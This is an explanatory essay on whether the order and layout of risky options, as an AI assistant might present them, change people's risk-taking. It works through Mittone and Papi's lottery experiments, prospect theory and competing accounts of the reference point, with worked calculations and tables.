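# How the Order and Layout of Risky Options in an AI Assistant's Answers Affect Users' Risk-Taking

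## Risky options, prospect theory and the ways to lay out a choice

An AI assistant is a system that informs or advises a person in conversation. When someone asks an assistant to compare two investments, or two treatments for the same illness, it can describe the first option completely and then the second, or it can give the best result of each option and then the worst result of each. Both answers contain the same facts, so someone who chose purely on the facts would pick the same option after either one.

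In laboratory experiments, the economists Luigi Mittone and Mauro Papi hid the details of risky options behind buttons and varied what each click uncovered. *Inducing alternative-based and characteristic-based search procedures in risky choice* (2020) found that people took more risk when a click showed one prize for all the options than when it showed one whole option. *Do Losses Matter?* (2023) found the reverse for options that included small losses. The participants were not talking to an AI system, so any conclusion about assistants is an inference, and its strength depends a lot on what "order" means and on how people read.

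### Two lotteries with the same average

Economists study such choices with lotteries, which are options with stated outcomes and probabilities. In their instructions to participants, Mittone and Papi gave the example of a lottery with a 70% chance of 5 euros and a 30% chance of 7.20 euros, and explained that it pays 5 euros in seven cases out of ten. The expected value of a lottery is its average outcome, calculated by multiplying each outcome by its probability and adding the results. Choosing a mortgage or a course of treatment is much messier, but a lottery keeps the features that matter for risk.

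A safer option might pay 9.60 euros with an 80% chance and 1.60 euros otherwise, while a riskier option pays 19.22 euros with a 40% chance and 0.52 euros otherwise. Both have an expected value of 8 euros (0.8 × 9.60 + 0.2 × 1.60 and 0.4 × 19.22 + 0.6 × 0.52). This pair comes from the 2023 experiments, where the amounts were in points worth 0.35 euros each.

The riskier option is a mean-preserving spread of the safer one, which means that it has the same expected value but more widely scattered outcomes. It can be built by adding a second draw to the safer option. Anyone who wins 9.60 euros must swap it for a gamble that pays 19.22 euros with a probability of 48.6% and 0.52 euros otherwise. Anyone who wins 1.60 euros must swap it for a gamble with the same two prizes but a 5.8% chance of the larger one. Each gamble is worth on average what it replaces, and together the two swaps produce exactly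 the riskier option.

Mittone and Papi, citing a 1970 result by Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz, point out that anyone averse to risk, however mildly, prefers the safer of two such lotteries. The result belongs to expected utility theory, the classical account in which a person weights the usefulness of each outcome by its true probability. It lets the researcher rank the options by risk without knowing participants' tastes. Both options also pay the same on average, which is rare among real investments, so a layout that moves people from one to the other changes the risk they take but not their average earnings.

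### Four things that "order" can mean

An assistant could describe the pair one option at a time:

> Option A gives you 9.60 euros with a chance of 80% and 1.60 euros with a chance of 20%. Option B gives you 19.22 euros with a chance of 40% and 0.52 euros with a chance of 60%.

This is an alternative-based presentation, "alternative" being the technical word for an option. A characteristic-based presentation describes one characteristic for all options before it moves to the next:

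> The higher prize is 9.60 euros with Option A (80% chance) and 19.22 euros with Option B (40% chance). The lower prize is 1.60 euros with Option A (20% chance) and 0.52 euros with Option B (60% chance).

A table shows everything at once, and leaves it to the reader whether to go along the rows or down the columns:

| | Higher prize | Lower prize |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 9.60 euros (80%) | 1.60 euros (20%) |
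| Option B | 19.22 euros (40%) | 0.52 euros (60%) |

Layout refers to which of these an assistant uses, and listing order refers to what comes first within it. The assistant can start with the safer or the riskier option, name the higher or the lower prize first, and put each prize before its probability ("9.60 euros with a chance of 80%") or after it. For two options with two outcomes each, these three decisions give eight versions of each layout, or sixteen in all, and every version contains the same eight numbers.

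Mittone and Papi varied the layout and tried to keep the rest of the presentation constant. They randomised where the options appeared on the screen, so that position didn't favour the riskier one, and kept each prize next to its probability. They didn't vary the order of the outcomes, though. The highest prize was always at the top in their 2020 study, and the gain was always above the loss in their 2023 study. They chose this order because it made the lotteries easier to compare, but they concede that it may have drawn attention to the high prizes. Strictly, their results therefore apply only to layouts that list the better outcome first.

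A layout can also separate prizes from their probabilities. Mittone and Papi describe a 2016 experiment by Aimone, Ball and King-Casas in which one display let people see either an outcome or its probability, but never both at once. They give this as one of several reasons for not treating that study as comparable to their own, although both found that the format affected choices.

A change of framing describes the same outcome as a loss instead of a gain, or the reverse, while a change of layout or listing order leaves every number and its sign as they were. Framed in losses, the safer option might be to receive 10 euros now, with an 80% chance of losing 0.40 euros and a 20% chance of losing 8.40 euros. The final amounts are still 9.60 and 1.60 euros. In a famous example, experimenters described the outcomes of a disease outbreak to some people in lives saved and to others in deaths. Between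 their two experiments of 2023, Mittone and Papi turned small losses into small gains by adding the same amount to every outcome. This was not reframing, because it changed what people could actually win.

Theories of rational choice assume description invariance, the principle that equivalent descriptions of a choice should produce the same preferences. Framing effects and layout effects both violate this principle, which is probably why people group them together.

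### What prospect theory computes

Prospect theory is the best-known attempt to describe how people actually choose between lotteries. Kahneman and Tversky (1979) proposed it in *Prospect Theory* as an alternative to expected utility theory, and Tversky and Kahneman (1992) revised it and estimated its parameters in *Advances in Prospect Theory*. The theory divides a choice into two phases. In the framing phase, a person forms a picture of the options and their outcomes. In the valuation phase, which is the only one the formulas cover, the person assigns a value to each option as pictured and chooses the one with the highest value.

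They begin from a reference point, the level from which a person counts an outcome as a gain or a loss. For an outcome that lies x above or below the reference point, the value is

$$v(x) = x^{0.88} \text{ for } x \ge 0, \qquad v(x) = -2.25\,(-x)^{0.88} \text{ for } x < 0.$$

The exponent 0.88 means that each further euro adds slightly less value than the one before. The factor 2.25 represents loss aversion, meaning that losing one euro hurts 2.25 times as much as gaining one euro pleases. Tversky and Kahneman saw this most directly in even gambles, where their median participant needed a 50% chance of winning 101 dollars to accept a 50% chance of losing 50 dollars.

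A second formula replaces the stated probability p with a decision weight. For gains it is

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{0.61}}{\left(p^{0.61} + (1-p)^{0.61}\right)^{1/0.61}}.$$

Small probabilities come out too large and moderate or large ones too small. A 5% chance counts as about 13%, and an 80% chance counts as only about 61%. (For losses the exponent is 0.69.) A lottery that gives a higher prize x with probability p and otherwise a lower prize y, both of them gains, then has the value

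$$V = w(p)\,v(x) + (1 - w(p))\,v(y).$$

The lower prize gets whatever weight the higher prize leaves over.

With a reference point of zero, every prize in the running example is a gain, so loss aversion plays no part. The value function turns 9.60 and 1.60 euros into 7.32 and 1.51, and 19.22 and 0.52 euros into 13.48 and 0.56. With the stated probabilities, the safer option has a value of 0.8 × 7.32 + 0.2 × 1.51, or about 6.16, and the riskier one 0.4 × 13.48 + 0.6 × 0.56, or about 5.73. The safer option has the higher value, as it must for anyone whose value curve flattens and who takes probabilities at face value.

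With decision weights applied, the 80% chance shrinks to 0.607, while the 40% chance shrinks only to 0.370. The safer option's value falls to 5.04 and the riskier one's to 5.34, so the person now prefers the riskier option. The safer option loses because its main attraction is a high probability of a decent prize, and the weighting function reduces that probability most. The same person would still prefer a certain 7 euros to either lottery, since the two are worth about 6.28 and 6.71 euros when converted back into money, but would take the riskier one if offered only the pair.

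The values 0.88 and 0.61 are medians from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who chose between lotteries and sure amounts in three one-hour sessions. With gains, 22 of the 25 avoided risk when the chance of winning was high and sought it when the chance was low, and with losses they did the opposite. The exact values are less reliable than this pattern. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) pooled 812 estimates from 166 papers. Its average for gains corresponds to an exponent of about 0.67, which gives a good deal more curvature than 0.88. For probabilities it uses a somewhat different formula, with one parameter for sensitivity (average 0.68) and one for general optimism (average 0.98). At these averages, an 80% chance counts as 72% and a 40% chance as 43%, and the safer option in the running example is ahead again, at about 3.65 to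 3.46.

| Method, with a reference point of zero | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| 1992 value function, stated probabilities | 6.16 | 5.73 |
| 1992 value function and decision weights | 5.04 | 5.34 |
| Averages from Imai and colleagues | 3.65 | 3.46 |

(Only the comparison within a row means anything, since the units differ from row to row.)

Prospect theory makes no prediction about this pair until someone supplies the parameters and the reference point, so it is too quick to say that the theory "predicts that people avoid risk with gains". The parameter estimates also vary with how researchers measure them. Imai and colleagues found that the measuring method was the best single predictor of the estimates. For example, studies that had people work through lists of sure amounts found noticeably less curvature than studies that offered plain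 choices between two lotteries. Imai and colleagues warn against reading this as cause and effect, since the studies differed in other ways too. Still, it is a reason to be wary of fitting parameters to a layout experiment after the fact and calling the result an explanation.

The reference point is also hard to determine. Zero is a natural guess for the running example, but a person who expected 5 euros would experience the lower prizes as losses, which would change the calculation. Even in an experiment, people may not adopt the reference point they are given. Harrison and Swarthout (2016), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, gave 177 undergraduates and 94 MBA students 100 lottery choices each. In some choices, participants first received money and then faced outcomes worded as losses from it. Most behaved as if they had subtracted the loss and judged the options by what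 they would take home. Harrison and Swarthout call this "devastating" to a direct application of the theory to those participants, though the theory did better when people had earned the money they stood to lose.

These formulas include prizes, probabilities and a reference point, but not which number a person saw first or which numbers were side by side. If layout changes choices, either it does so earlier, in the framing phase, for which Tversky and Kahneman admit that "no formal theory" exists, or the people choosing are not doing anything like this calculation.

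### How people search, and how researchers watch them

Whether people do such a calculation depends partly on how they gather information. Psychologists' standard distinction between two kinds of search goes back to *The Adaptive Decision Maker* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1993). In alternative-based search, a person examines all the characteristics of one option, then moves on to the next option. In characteristic-based search, a person examines one characteristic across all the options, then moves on to the next characteristic. In a grid with options as rows and characteristics as columns, alternative-based search runs along the rows and characteristic-based search runs down the columns.

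Goh and Stevens (2021), in *Attribute-based choice*, illustrate two ways of comparing options. A café sells a small drink for $3.50 and a large one for $3.75. A customer can judge how good a deal each drink is, then compare those judgments. Or the customer can compare the sizes, then the prices, and notice that a lot more drink costs only 25 cents more.

Each kind of search suits different rules for choosing. Prospect theory needs a value for each whole option, so it fits a search by alternative. Elimination by aspects, a rule in which a person drops every option that fails on one characteristic and then looks at another characteristic, fits a search by characteristic. The fit is loose, though, because someone can look along the columns, remember the numbers and compute a value for each row.

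To learn whether people search by alternative or by characteristic, researchers have to record where they look. Mouselab, one of the first computer tools for this, hides the cells in a table of payoffs and probabilities and lets the participant open them one at a time. *Automatic discovery and description of human planning strategies* describes the version in which people click on the cells; in other versions they move the cursor over them. Opening several cells in a row within one lottery suggests search by alternative, while jumping from the top prize of one lottery to the top prize of another suggests search by characteristic.

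But opening boxes takes effort, and the effort can change what people do. *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk* gives this as a reason to use eye tracking, which records where a person looks while all the information stays in view. A hybrid method, the decision-moving window, hides each piece of information until the person looks at it. The psychologists Franco-Watkins and Johnson compared the three methods, and Mittone and Papi quote their observation that people seemed to choose the riskier gamble more often with the moving window than with mouse tracing. The measuring instrument may therefore produce a small layout effect. This is less of a problem when an experiment uses the same kind of instrument in both conditions it compares.

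Researchers have not settled whether people left to themselves search across lotteries or within them. According to Mittone and Papi, an eye-tracking study by Arieli, Ben-Ami and Rubinstein found that people searched across lotteries when the expected values were hard to work out, and mixed the two kinds of search when the arithmetic was easy. Mittone and Papi think that people mostly search within lotteries, partly because participants who saw everything at once chose much like those who opened one lottery at a time. This evidence is indirect, since different searches can lead to similar choices.

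*Temporal Discounting and Search Habits* reports work by Reeck and colleagues on choices between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. People who mostly looked within an option appeared more impatient than people who mostly compared across options. Observation alone can't show whether the search shapes the choice or impatient people happen to search that way, so Reeck and colleagues also encouraged people to search in one way or the other, and their choices changed.

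Mittone and Papi did the same for risk, using the Mouselab idea as a treatment instead of a recording device. In their alternative-based display, each lottery had a button. Clicking it revealed all the prizes and probabilities of that lottery and hid those of the lottery opened before. In the characteristic-based display, clicking on the highest prize of any lottery, for example, revealed the highest prize of every lottery, with the probabilities, and hid whatever had been open before. A third group saw everything from the start. Participants could go back as often as they liked within 40 seconds.

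The layout makes one kind of search easier than the other, though, as Mittone and Papi acknowledge, it doesn't force anyone to think in a particular way. It can also affect how much information people look at. In the 2020 experiment, participants opened all the available information in 97% of the problems with the alternative-based display, but in 85% with the characteristic-based one.

An assistant's written answer constrains how people search less than the buttons did, because all of the text stays visible. Someone reading the option-by-option version of the running example can jump from 9.60 to 19.22 euros, which is search by characteristic in an alternative-based text. Someone reading the other version can piece Option A together from two sentences. The assistant controls only the layout, whereas the button experiments tied layout and search closely together, so the effect of a written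 layout is presumably smaller. A spoken answer may be closer to the buttons, since the listener has to remember the first option while hearing about the second, but neither of Mittone and Papi's papers tested speech or running text.

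## The view that comparing prizes across options makes the largest prize decide

Mittone and Papi attribute their 2020 result to a shift in attention. A characteristic-based display puts the highest prizes of all the lotteries side by side, so the differences between them stand out. People look at those prizes more than at the others, stop weighing them against the chance of winning, and lean towards the lottery with the largest prize, which in this experiment was always the riskiest.

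Psychologists call this a move from a compensatory to a non-compensatory rule. Under a compensatory rule, a strength in one characteristic can make up for a weakness in another. In the running example, the 80% chance of winning 9.60 euros can make up for the lack of a 19.22-euro prize. Prospect theory and expected value are both compensatory. Under a non-compensatory rule, one characteristic determines the choice regardless of the others. One of the simplest is the largest-prize rule, which researchers call maximax. Someone who follows it chooses the lottery with the highest top prize. In the example, they would choose the lottery with the 19.22-euro prize even if the chance of winning it were 1% instead of 40%.

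Mittone and Papi think that people normally weigh prizes and probabilities together, and that they choose by comparing prizes across options only when something like the characteristic-based display leads them to.

### The experiment in Trento

The participants were 226 students at the University of Trento, most of them undergraduates in economics. The alternative-based display was used by 76 students and the characteristic-based display by 72, while the other 78 saw everything at once. Each student faced 18 choice problems, two for every combination of two, three or four lotteries with two, three or four prizes. All prizes were between 0 and 12 euros, and every lottery had an expected value of 6 euros. At the end, the software picked one of the 18 problems at random and played the lottery the student had chosen for real money.

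Of two lotteries listed in Mittone and Papi's supplement, the safer one pays 7.20 euros with a 52% chance and 4.70 euros otherwise, and the riskier one pays 10.90 euros with a 51% chance and 0.90 euros otherwise. In the alternative-based display, a click showed both prizes of one lottery with their chances. In the characteristic-based display, a click on the higher prize showed 7.20 euros (52%) next to 10.90 euros (51%), and a click on the lower prize replaced these with 4.70 euros (48%) and 0.90 euros (49%).

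Mittone and Papi measured risk-taking by ranking the lotteries in each problem from safest to riskiest and scoring each choice from 0 for the safest to 1 for the riskiest. With three lotteries, the middle one scores 0.5. The riskiness index is the average score of the chosen lotteries.

| Display | Participants | Riskiness index | Problems in which participants opened everything |
|---|---|---|---|
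| Alternative-based | 76 | 0.29 | 97% |
| Characteristic-based | 72 | 0.47 | 85% |
| Everything shown | 78 | 0.33 | (nothing hidden) |

The characteristic-based group took clearly more risk than either of the others, and chance is very unlikely to explain this. But the small gap between 0.29 and 0.33 could easily be chance (p = 0.15).

To check whether the groups differed in their taste for risk from the start, Mittone and Papi began each session with a task in which participants decided how many of 100 boxes to collect. Each box earned 3 cents, but one hid a bomb that wiped out the earnings from the task if it was collected. Someone indifferent to risk collects 50 boxes. About 60% of participants collected fewer, which counts as risk aversion, and this share was almost the same in all three groups. The layout effect appeared among risk-averse and risk-seeking participants separately, and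 among both women and men.

The characteristic-based group took more risk at all nine problem sizes, but the difference from the alternative-based group was statistically significant at only six. The exceptions were problems with two prizes and four lotteries, and problems with three prizes and either two or four lotteries. These exceptions follow no obvious pattern, and some of the variation is probably noise, since each person had only two problems of each size.

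### What people looked at

The click data give the attention account some direct support. When lotteries had two prizes, participants in the characteristic-based group opened the higher prizes more often than the lower ones. In the alternative-based group, participants choosing among three or four lotteries tended to open the safer ones more often, as one might expect of people who mostly dislike risk and judge each lottery as a whole.

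The record of which prizes participants opened fits this view less well for lotteries with three or four prizes. Participants opened the second-highest prizes most often and the lowest prizes least often, although someone following the largest-prize rule would not need the second-highest prize. One possible reason is that the second-highest prize had a better chance than the highest in 23 of these 36 lotteries. One lottery, for example, offered 7.60 euros with a 4% chance and 7.50 euros with a 49% chance. If that is why people looked there, they were paying attention to probabilities, although under this account they had stopped doing so. The screen design may also have contributed, because each click hid the prizes opened before, and someone who works down a list and then back up passes the middle of it twice.

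Clicking on a prize more often doesn't necessarily mean giving it more weight in the choice, either. In Mittone and Papi's later experiment with small losses, people using the characteristic-based display again opened the better outcomes more often, but they chose more safely.

Mittone and Papi argue that unopened information can't have caused the effect, because the inspection rate was 85%. That seems too strong. In two-prize problems, a participant in the characteristic-based group who didn't open everything had seen either the higher prizes or the lower prizes, but not both. If people had seen only high prizes and taken the riskiest lottery in all of the 15% of problems with something left unopened, and had otherwise chosen like the alternative-based group, the index would be 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.29, or about 0.40. That is more than half of the way from 0.29 to 0.47.

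This is an upper limit, and the real contribution is probably much smaller. Participants skipped the most in problems with two prizes and four lotteries, where they opened everything only 76% of the time. This is one of the three problem sizes where risk-taking did not differ significantly between the groups. Still, the groups differed in how thoroughly they searched. In the tests in Mittone and Papi's supplement, this difference is significant at the 5% level for eight of the nine problem sizes, although they write that it is not generally significant.

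### How far the choices moved

In all three of Mittone and Papi's lists, the riskier the lottery, the higher its top prize, so anyone who always followed the largest-prize rule would have scored exactly 1. The characteristic-based group scored 0.47, so not everyone followed the rule every time. If the group's remaining choices were like those of the alternative-based group, which scored 0.29, the rule would account for about a quarter of the characteristic-based group's choices (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.29 ≈ 0.47).

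A group average can be the same whether a quarter of the participants always use the rule or all of them use it occasionally. Distinguishing these cases requires fitting rules to each person's choices. Liu, Wei and Li (2021) did this with different lotteries in *Influence of the Manner of Information Presentation on Risky Choice*. Even when people saw prizes and probabilities on separate screens, expected value described the choices of 87% of them better than the largest-prize rule did.

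The score of 0.47 is close to 0.5, the average score for picking lotteries at random, however many lotteries there are. A display that merely confused people would therefore have produced nearly the same result as one that drew them to large prizes.

Confusion is hard to rule out from the averages alone, but other results make it unlikely. Confusion should affect choices most in large problems, but the effect was clearest in the smallest ones, which had two lotteries with two prizes each. Risk-seeking participants also took more risk with the characteristic-based display, and random choice would have raised their scores only if they had otherwise leaned towards the safer lotteries. In the later experiment with losses, the same kind of display moved choices further from 0.5, whereas confusion should have moved them closer.

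A stronger alternative explanation also relies on attention but doesn't assume that the largest prize decides. In the pair of lotteries above, the first click shows 7.20 euros at 52% next to 10.90 euros at 51%. Even to someone who takes full account of the probabilities, the riskier lottery looks much better in this comparison, because its higher prize contributes 5.56 euros to the expected value and the safer lottery's contributes only 3.74. The lower prizes favour the safer lottery by the same 1.82 euros, because the two expected values are equal. Someone who uses all the probabilities will therefore still pick the riskier lottery if they give slightly more weight to the first comparison than to the second.

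This would have happened often in Trento. In the two-prize lotteries, every higher prize had a chance of between 40% and 60%, so a larger prize was seldom much less likely than a smaller one. In 126 of the 153 possible pairs of these 18 lotteries, the riskier lottery's higher prize is the larger of the two, even after each is multiplied by its probability. The 2020 choices therefore can't show whether people stopped trading prizes off against probabilities, which is the central step in Mittone and Papi's account, or kept doing so but gave the top of the list too much weight.

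These two possibilities are easier to distinguish with lotteries in which the large prize is also much less likely. In the running example, the higher prizes contribute almost the same amount (0.8 × 9.60 = 7.68 and 0.4 × 19.22 = 7.69), so only the largest-prize rule gives a clear reason to prefer the riskier option. Mittone and Papi used lotteries of this kind in their later gains-only experiment, and the gap between the two displays was about half as large (0.37 against 0.28, p about 0.06). This is roughly what we would expect if both processes affected choices in 2020, but the evidence is weak because the later experiment was online and had fewer participants, from a different population.

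### Why the largest prize and not the smallest?

Comparing prizes across lotteries can favour the safer option as well as the riskier one. The minimax rule, for example, compares the lowest prize of each lottery and selects the lottery where that prize is highest. In the running example, it selects the safer option, whose lowest prize is 1.60 euros, compared with 0.52 euros for the riskier one.

Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *The Priority Heuristic*, proposed a rule for comparing options on one characteristic at a time. For gains, the person first compares the lowest prizes and stops if they differ by at least a tenth of the highest prize on offer. In the running example, the lowest prizes differ by 1.08 euros, which is less than the required 1.92, so the person next compares the chances of getting them. These are 20% and 60%, well over the required difference of ten percentage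 points, so the person takes the safer option, whose lowest prize is less likely. The highest prize, 19.22 euros, is used only to set the first threshold.

Pachur, Suter and Hertwig (2017), in *How the twain can meet*, simulated choices by each of these rules and fitted prospect theory to them. With gains, the largest-prize rule produced choices that looked risk-seeking, while minimax and the priority heuristic produced choices that looked risk-averse. All of these rules are non-compensatory and suit a search by characteristic. So even if the characteristic-based display did push people towards non-compensatory rules, something else must have led them to the one that favours large prizes.

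Listing order is the most obvious candidate, since the highest prize was always at the top and the instructions told the characteristic-based group so. Participants could start at the bottom, but people usually start reading at the top. Mittone and Papi point out that the order was the same for all three groups. Order alone therefore can't explain the difference between them, but order and layout could still have acted together. The alternative-based display listed the high prize first but showed the low prize at the same moment, whereas someone who started at the top of the characteristic-based display saw only high prizes until the next click.

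Large amounts may attract some attention wherever they appear. *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice* reports an experiment in which the higher value came first for half of the participants and the lower value came first for the other half. Participants spent 29.5% of their clicks on the largest amounts and 27.0% on the smallest. The effect is modest at best, because the difference is small and the largest amount was a loss in half of the problems.

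Mittone and Papi proposed repeating their experiment with the prizes in ascending order, and suggested that people might then switch to something like minimax and choose the safest lotteries. Nobody appears to have published such a repeat. If the effect reversed, a characteristic-based layout would not inherently encourage risk or caution, but would increase the influence of whichever prize it lists first. If people still took more risk with the lowest prizes at the top, large prizes would have to attract them for some reason other than position, which would make Mittone and Papi's account much stronger.

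## The view that the layout moves the point from which gains and losses are counted

If comparing prizes across options leads people to choose the option with the largest prize, a characteristic-based layout should make them take more risk whenever the riskier option has the larger top prize. Mittone and Papi preregistered this prediction for *Do Losses Matter?*, in which every lottery also carried a chance of losing a little money, but the layout made people take less risk.

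In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the losses with small gains, and the effect returned to its original direction. To explain both results, they suggest that the layout changes a person's reference point, and therefore which outcomes feel like losses.

### The experiment with small losses

Between October 2021 and April 2022, 181 people from the University of Trento's pool of volunteers took part online, on a video call with an experimenter. The alternative-based display went to 64 of them and the characteristic-based display to 60, while 57 saw everything at once. Each person faced nine problems, one for every pairing of a safer with a riskier lottery from this list (in points):

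| Lottery | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Safer 1 | 7.60 (80%) | −0.40 (20%) |
| Safer 2 | 8.70 (70%) | −0.30 (30%) |
| Safer 3 | 10.40 (60%) | −0.60 (40%) |
| Riskier 1 | 17.22 (40%) | −1.48 (60%) |
| Riskier 2 | 23.15 (30%) | −1.35 (70%) |
| Riskier 3 | 35.00 (20%) | −1.25 (80%) |

These are mixed choices, in which some outcomes are positive and some negative. All six lotteries have an expected value of 6 points. At 0.35 euros a point, the largest possible loss was about half a euro. Participants also received 10 points for taking part, so a loss only reduced what they took home.

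With two lotteries per problem, the riskiness index is the share of choices that went to the riskier one. It was 0.22 with the characteristic-based display, or about two of the nine problems, and 0.31 with each of the other displays, or nearly three. The characteristic-based group's index was significantly lower, statistically, than that of the alternative-based group (p about 0.02) and the group that saw everything (p about 0.01).

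The idea that people choose the lottery with the largest prize can't explain this, because the riskier lottery had the larger gain in all nine problems. Neither can the milder idea that people multiply prizes by their chances but give too much weight to the top of the list. The gains contribute 6.89 to 7.00 points to the expected value of the riskier lotteries and 6.08 to 6.24 points to that of the safer ones, so people who gave the gains extra weight should have taken more risk. Participants did look at the gains more, opening them 1.77 times per problem on average, compared with 1.10 times for the losses.

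### The same lotteries without losses

Mittone and Papi suspected that the small losses caused the effect. They registered a second prediction that the effect would reverse if they added 2 points to every outcome, and tested it on 129 people from the same pool. They also lowered the value of a point to 0.30 euros so that people would earn about the same as before. The running example is the first pair of lotteries after the 2 points were added, in which the safer option pays 9.60 or 1.60 points and the riskier one pays 19.22 or 0.52.

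| Display | Riskiness with small losses | Riskiness with gains only |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative-based | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Characteristic-based | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Everything shown | 0.31 | 0.34 |

The characteristic-based group now took the most risk, as Mittone and Papi had found in 2020, but the evidence for this half of the reversal is weaker. The difference from the alternative-based group has a p-value of 0.06 or 0.07, depending on the test, which is above the usual 5% threshold. A one-sided test, which would give about 0.03, could be defended because the direction was registered in advance. The difference from the group that saw everything is small and not significant, so the reversal holds only in comparison with the alternative-based display.

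The contrast between the experiments is more convincing than the second experiment alone. The characteristic-based group's index rose from 0.22 to 0.37 (p below 0.001), while neither of the other groups changed significantly. The gap between the characteristic-based and alternative-based displays went from −0.09 to +0.09, a change of 0.18. The reported p-values imply a standard error of roughly 0.06 for that change, which puts it about three standard errors from zero.

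One weakness is that people who saw different displays usually took part on different days, with three dates per display in the first experiment and two in the second. Anything unusual about one session would have affected only one group. In the first experiment, at least, the groups were similar in gender and in how much risk they took in the separate hidden-bomb task.

Nobody appears to have repeated the two experiments. The manuscript dates from September 2023. The University of Aberdeen, where Papi works, lists it as an article in the *Review of Behavioral Economics* but gives no volume or page numbers. EconPapers' contents list for the journal, which runs to the third issue of 2025, doesn't include it.

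Even so, the first experiment shows that "characteristic-based layouts encourage risk" is not a safe rule. Two economists who had studied the effect closely used the rule to predict choices with a possible loss, which most real investments have, and got the direction wrong.

### From attention to the reference point

In the characteristic-based display, a click shows one outcome of each lottery instead of a whole lottery. People then look more at the high prizes than the low ones. In the gains-only experiment, they opened the high prizes 1.80 times per problem and the low prizes 1.22 times. The proposed explanation is that this attention raises the level people treat as neutral, so more of the possible outcomes fall below it and feel like losses. Prospect theory holds that people seek risk when they face losses, so they would choose the riskier lottery.

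In the other two displays, people see both outcomes of a lottery together. Mittone and Papi think this keeps the reference point moderate because the low prize and the probabilities also influence it.

For mixed choices, they expect the opposite. The plus and minus signs already separate gains from losses, so zero is the natural reference point. They argue that the reference point is then lower with the characteristic-based display than with the others, so fewer outcomes feel like losses and people choose more safely.

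This second part is hard to reconcile with the first. Participants concentrated on the better outcomes about as much when losses were possible as when they were not, so if that attention raises the reference point in one experiment, it should also raise it in the other. Mittone and Papi write that seeing whole lotteries keeps the reference point within a narrower range, making it higher than in the characteristic-based group when there are losses and lower when there are none. They describe the pattern they need without explaining why attention to large gains would leave the reference point low when there are no losses.

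They acknowledge that they built the account after seeing the results, and call it "only speculative". Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu (2020), in *Searching for the Reference Point*, object that a theory that does not specify the reference point has "extra freedom in deriving predictions". If a group takes more risk, one can always say that its reference point must have risen.

### What happens when the reference point rises

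Prospect theory's formulas limit this freedom, since they give a value for each option at any reference point. Suppose someone in the gains-only experiment expects the average of 8 points and counts everything from there. The safer option then offers an 80% chance of a gain of 1.60 and a 20% chance of a loss of 6.40. The riskier option offers a 40% chance of a gain of 11.22 and a 60% chance of a loss of 7.48. With the 1992 value function and the stated probabilities, their values are

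$$V_{\text{safer}} = 0.8 \times 1.60^{0.88} - 0.2 \times 2.25 \times 6.40^{0.88} \approx -1.10,$$

$$V_{\text{riskier}} = 0.4 \times 11.22^{0.88} - 0.6 \times 2.25 \times 7.48^{0.88} \approx -4.57.$$

The safer option wins easily, and by much more than it does with a reference point of zero. The same calculation for other reference points gives:

| Reference point | Safer option | Riskier option | Preferred |
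|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.16 | 5.73 | safer |
| 1.60 | 4.99 | 3.55 | safer |
| 8.00 | −1.10 | −4.57 | safer |
| 9.60 | −2.80 | −6.47 | safer |
| 12.00 | −7.42 | −9.29 | safer |
| 16.00 | −13.92 | −13.92 | tie |
| 19.22 | −18.82 | −17.76 | riskier |

As the reference point rises from zero, the safer option's advantage over the riskier one grows until the reference point reaches about 9.60, then shrinks to zero at 16. A modest rise therefore predicts safer choices, but the explanation only works if it predicts riskier ones.

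It is a mistake to infer more risk-taking from more losses. Prospect theory predicts risk-seeking when all the outcomes are losses and none of them is very unlikely. When each option can end in either a gain or a loss, loss aversion matters more, and it counts against the option with the larger and more likely loss. At a reference point of 8, the riskier option has a 60% chance of a loss, compared with 20% for the safer one. Even at 12, where every outcome of the safer option is a loss, that option still has the higher value because its most likely loss is only 2.40 points.

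The running example is also the pair most favorable to the explanation. In the other eight pairs, the options tie only at higher reference points, up to about 30 points.

Different parameters change the reference point at which the two options tie, but the account still fails for most people. The table leaves out decision weights. With the 1992 weights included, the riskier option is slightly ahead at a reference point of zero, falls behind at about 0.8, and regains the lead only at 11.6. A small rise from zero would therefore turn a preference for the riskier option into a preference for the safer one. Baillon and colleagues estimated a much more curved value function, with an exponent of about 0.50, and loss aversion of 2.34. With their values and the stated probabilities, the options tie at a reference point of about 10.6.

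| Assumptions | Reference point above which the riskier option wins |
|---|---|
| 1992 value function, stated probabilities | 16.0 |
| 1992 value function and decision weights | 11.6 |
| Curvature and loss aversion from Baillon and colleagues, stated probabilities | 10.6 |
| 1992 curvature, no loss aversion, stated probabilities | 9.6 |

The last row matters because researchers disagree about whether people are loss averse at all over sums this small. Even without loss aversion, the reference point would have to reach 9.60, the safer option's best prize. Someone with that reference point would see winning this prize, which happens 80% of the time, as only breaking even.

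### Which reference points people use

Whether a layout could push people that far depends partly on where their reference points usually are. Mittone and Papi mention three possible reference points for choices without losses: the average of the outcomes, the expected value, and the largest amount a person can be sure of getting. In the running example, these are about 7.7, 8 and 1.60 points. The safer option is clearly more attractive at all three.

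Baillon and colleagues measured how common such reference points are. They had 139 students and employees of the Technical University of Moldova each make 70 choices between two options with stated outcomes and probabilities. Each participant had a one-in-three chance of playing one choice for real, and those who did won, on average, more than half an average week's salary. The researchers then estimated which of six rules for setting the reference point best described each person's choices, along with that person's curvature, loss aversion and probability weighting.

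| Reference point | Share of participants | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| What the person has before choosing | 30% | 0 |
| The largest amount the person can be sure of | 30% | 1.60 |
| The lottery itself | 20% | no single value |
| The smaller of the two top prizes | 10% | 9.60 |
| The expected value of the lottery | 6% | 8.00 |
| The most likely outcome | 1% | 9.60 |

(The shares are median estimates and don't add up to exactly 100%.)

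The second rule generalises a habit researchers had noticed in medical decisions. People choosing between a guaranteed number of years of life and a gamble often described the gamble by what they could gain or lose compared with the guaranteed number.

Someone who uses the lottery itself as the reference point compares each outcome with the others that the same lottery could have produced. With the safer option, this person has a 16% chance of feeling 8 points better off than they might have been, and the same chance of feeling 8 points worse off. With the riskier option, both chances are 24% and the difference is 18.70 points. Loss aversion again favours the safer option, by about 1.25 to 3.95.

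So the safer option has the higher value under all six rules, at least with the 1992 value function and the stated probabilities. None of the rules sets the reference point above 9.60.

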